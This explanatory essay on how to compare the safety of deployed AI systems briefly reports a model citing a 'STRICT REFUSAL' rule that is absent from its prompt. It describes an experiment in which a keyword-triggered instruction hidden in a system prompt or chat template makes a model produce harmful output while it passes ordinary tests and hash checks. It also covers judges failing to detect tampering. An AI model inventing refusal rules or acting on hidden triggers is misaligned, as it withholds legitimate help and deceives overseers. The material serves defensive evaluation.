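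A deployed system can change even when its name doesn't. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases in 19 months. Content filtering can also differ between providers of the same model. Microsoft's Azure applies it by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own service offers without it. The LessWrong post *the name is not the model* compares two routes to a model with the same name. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged prompt. No refusals on the other route did so. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden software layer may have supplied it.

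GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends reporting how adequate the safeguards are for each major deployment, instead of once per model. This would help account for differences between platforms, but outsiders would still have to trust that the provider had described the live system correctly.

Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a short code calculated from the deployed files that changes if those files change. A tester who records the hash can later check whether the service still runs the same files.

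### What better judges cannot detect

Outsiders could try to identify a system from its replies instead. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found it difficult to detect from queries and answers alone whether a provider has secretly swapped in a cheaper model. An October 2026 paper extends the problem from the model to the rest of the system.

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided a deployed agent into six components: the model, system prompt, tools, document retrieval, supporting software, and the code that edits the final output. They changed one component at a time in ways that mostly preserved the outputs under test, then measured how often judges of different strength accepted the replies.

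| Judge | Replies accepted, unaltered system | Replies accepted, altered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are worse at detecting tampering, but their results support a more modest conclusion. The two AI judges also accepted more replies from the unaltered system than the rules did, and the gap between the two acceptance rates doesn't decline steadily. It is 9.0 points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. The main argument doesn't depend on a trend, though, because correctly recognizing a good answer doesn't show which system wrote it. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of replies from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from a system with an altered prompt.

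They also prove a limit that applies to any judge. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' output distributions on the test requests, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. After N randomly drawn requests,

P(alarm | altered system) − P(alarm | unaltered system) ≤ Nε.

If a change affects one request in 10,000, a test with 100 requests can flag the altered system at most one percentage point more often than the original. If the change affects none of the requests the test might send, sending more of them will not help detect it.

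A change to a system can be harmful even if the test shows no difference between the original and altered versions. In one experiment, researchers hid an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when the user's message contained a trigger word. On the ordinary test, the altered version of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, made the same decisions as the original every time. When the trigger appeared, 81% of its outputs were harmful.

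Comparing hashes of the declared components with those of the running ones revealed this change immediately. However, the check covers only declared components. When the researchers hid the same instruction in the chat template, which formats messages for the model and which the provider had not declared, the hashes still matched. But a harmless rewording of the prompt produced a mismatch.

Su and colleagues therefore recommend that reports include a record of the system's components, a list of which components the record covers, a list of the behaviors the test covers, and a review of any mismatch. Their experiments used mostly artificial tasks and small models. A dishonest provider could also forge a record that nobody else checks, so signed records or hardware that verifies the running software would be stronger evidence. If both companies cooperate, even a self-reported record would prevent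 many accidental mix-ups.

### Sending the same requests to both systems

Once testers know which versions they have, they can draw a random sample of requests from the target population and send each one to both systems. They should use accounts with no chat history and send the requests to both systems at about the same time and in random order, so that an update during the test is less likely to affect only one system.

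Suppose they draw 10,000 requests and sort them by what happened.

| | B harmful | B not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 60 | 40 |
| A not harmful | 90 | 9,810 |

A gave harmful output on 100 requests (1.0%) and B on 150 (1.5%). Both systems failed on 60 requests, so the difference comes entirely from the 130 where only one failed, 40 for A and 90 for B. If the systems were equally safe, those 130 would split about evenly. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such comparisons.

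With b for the requests that only B failed, c for those that only A failed, and n for all requests, the difference and its standard error are

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.72. Treating the results as two separate samples would give a wider interval, from 0.19 to 0.81. Testers would need about 1.9 times as many requests per system to get the same precision without pairing.

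Pairing works best for single replies. In a longer conversation, the user's second message depends on the first reply, so the two conversations soon diverge. Testers can replay the same opening to both systems, or randomly assign each user to one system, which loses the benefit of pairing.

The result may no longer hold when either company changes its product. *RADE* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of requests and measuring how often an update changes the type of outcome, such as from an answer to a refusal:

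D = P(outcome before the update ≠ outcome after it).

If an update to A changes the outcome on 2% of requests, it could easily erase a lead of half a percentage point, so testers would need to inspect those requests. D does not detect when an answer is replaced by a more harmful one, so *RADE* pairs it with a separate check of the content. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to conduct a full new evaluation after a large shift in abilities or refusals, update documentation after a smaller drift in behavior, and disclose changes to components such as filters.

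### Accounting for every request

Clinical trial reports usually include a flow chart that accounts for every patient, including those the researchers excluded or lost contact with. Safety reports could do the same for requests. Here is a possible flow for the 10,000 requests above.

| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the target population | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Left out because they had attachments | 400 | 400 |
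| Sent to the system | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocked by the input filter | 900 | 200 |
| Refused by the model | 300 | 900 |
| Answered by the model | 8,800 | 8,900 |
| Answers blocked by the output filter | 120 | 50 |
| Answers delivered | 8,680 | 8,850 |
| – judged harmful | 100 | 150 |
| – judged harmless | 8,500 | 8,690 |
| – no verdict from the judge | 80 | 10 |

The last line changes the conclusion. In the paired table, answers without a verdict count as harmless. If all of them were harmful, A's rate of harmful answers would be 1.8% and B's 1.6%. The small p-value doesn't rule this out, because it accounts only for chance in the sample. Evaluators should read those 90 answers before concluding that A is safer.

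The chart also lets readers recalculate the scores by their own rules. It shows that the claim does not cover requests with attachments, and that A relies mostly on its filters while B relies mostly on refusals. A stopped or declined 1,320 requests and B 1,150, but these totals don't show how many of the requests were legitimate. GovAI therefore wants safeguard results to include the false positive rate on harmless prompts.

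### Crossing models with filters

The paired test compares complete systems, so it cannot show whether the model or the filter accounts for the difference. If testers have enough access, they can run each model with each filter. The table shows invented rates of harmful output for the four combinations.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 8% |
| Model B | 1% | 3% |

People can buy System A, which is Model A with Filter A (2%), or System B, which is Model B with Filter B (3%). System A is safer because of its filter, since Model B does better than Model A with either filter. Neither company sells the safest combination, Model B with Filter A.

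The effect of changing either component depends on the other. Replacing Model A with Model B lowers the rate by one point under Filter A and by five points under Filter B. Replacing Filter A with Filter B raises the rate by six points with Model A and by two with Model B. On average, changing the model lowers the rate by three points and changing the filter raises it by four, which adds up to the one-point difference between the two products.

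The individual cells are more useful to a developer than the averages. For example, Filter B may miss many of the requests that Model A handles badly. A company that already uses Model A would then gain more than the average from changing its filter.

For a fixed set of requests, testers can run both filters on each model's saved replies instead of doing a full experiment on each of the four combinations of model and filter. This doesn't work when attackers adapt, because they would look for different weaknesses in each combination. It also doesn't work when a filter reads one model's internal signals, or when a system passes blocked requests to another model.

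Competitors are unlikely to lend each other their filters, so the crossed design is most practical within one company. A developer launching a new model and a new filter together could test both the old and new models with each filter. Anthropic's prompt injection results, discussed earlier, come close to this by covering two models with older and improved safeguards.

### Attackers, single failures and private logs

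A random sample of requests reveals little about how well a system withstands skilled attackers, so testers could measure that separately. They could sample harmful goals and give several attack teams equal time and money against each system. Since teams learn as they go, half should start with A and half with B. Testers should then report the success rate for attackers of that skill, or the time and money they needed, alongside the rate for ordinary use. FAR.AI adds that an attacker stopped by one system may move on to a weaker one, so choosing the safer product protects its buyer more than it protects the public.

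Even this design covers only harms that the testers thought of. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* distinguishes searching for failures within a stated threat model, which suits automation, from discovering new kinds of harm. It proposes measuring discovery by how fast evaluators find harms that nobody had cataloged.

Another objection is that much red teaming aims to find one serious failure rather than estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that their requirements do not apply to such work, which they call a type of "existence proof". Wu, Zhang and Yu argued similarly in September 2026 that a single success proves some harm remains possible, but a better score on a local test does not prove that a system is safer. The experiment by Su and colleagues illustrates this, because the system with the hidden trigger matched the original throughout the ordinary test.

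If A does better than B on the same random sample, the result supports the limited claim that A fails less often on the sampled population, within a margin of error. A single failure found in A is enough reason for its developer to start fixing it, but it doesn't show that A is worse than B unless somebody searched B just as hard.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many problems in published comparisons can't feasibly be corrected afterward without detailed records, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study. The most practical objection to complete records is that they are expensive and sensitive. But the flow chart needs only counts, and the paired analysis needs only one outcome code per request and system. A provider could publish these counts and codes without releasing any text, and let an independent auditor check a sample of the underlying replies.

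If a provider declines, outsiders may not be free to collect the data themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking outright or have broader terms against competing uses that could discourage it. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, possibly only if testers disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.
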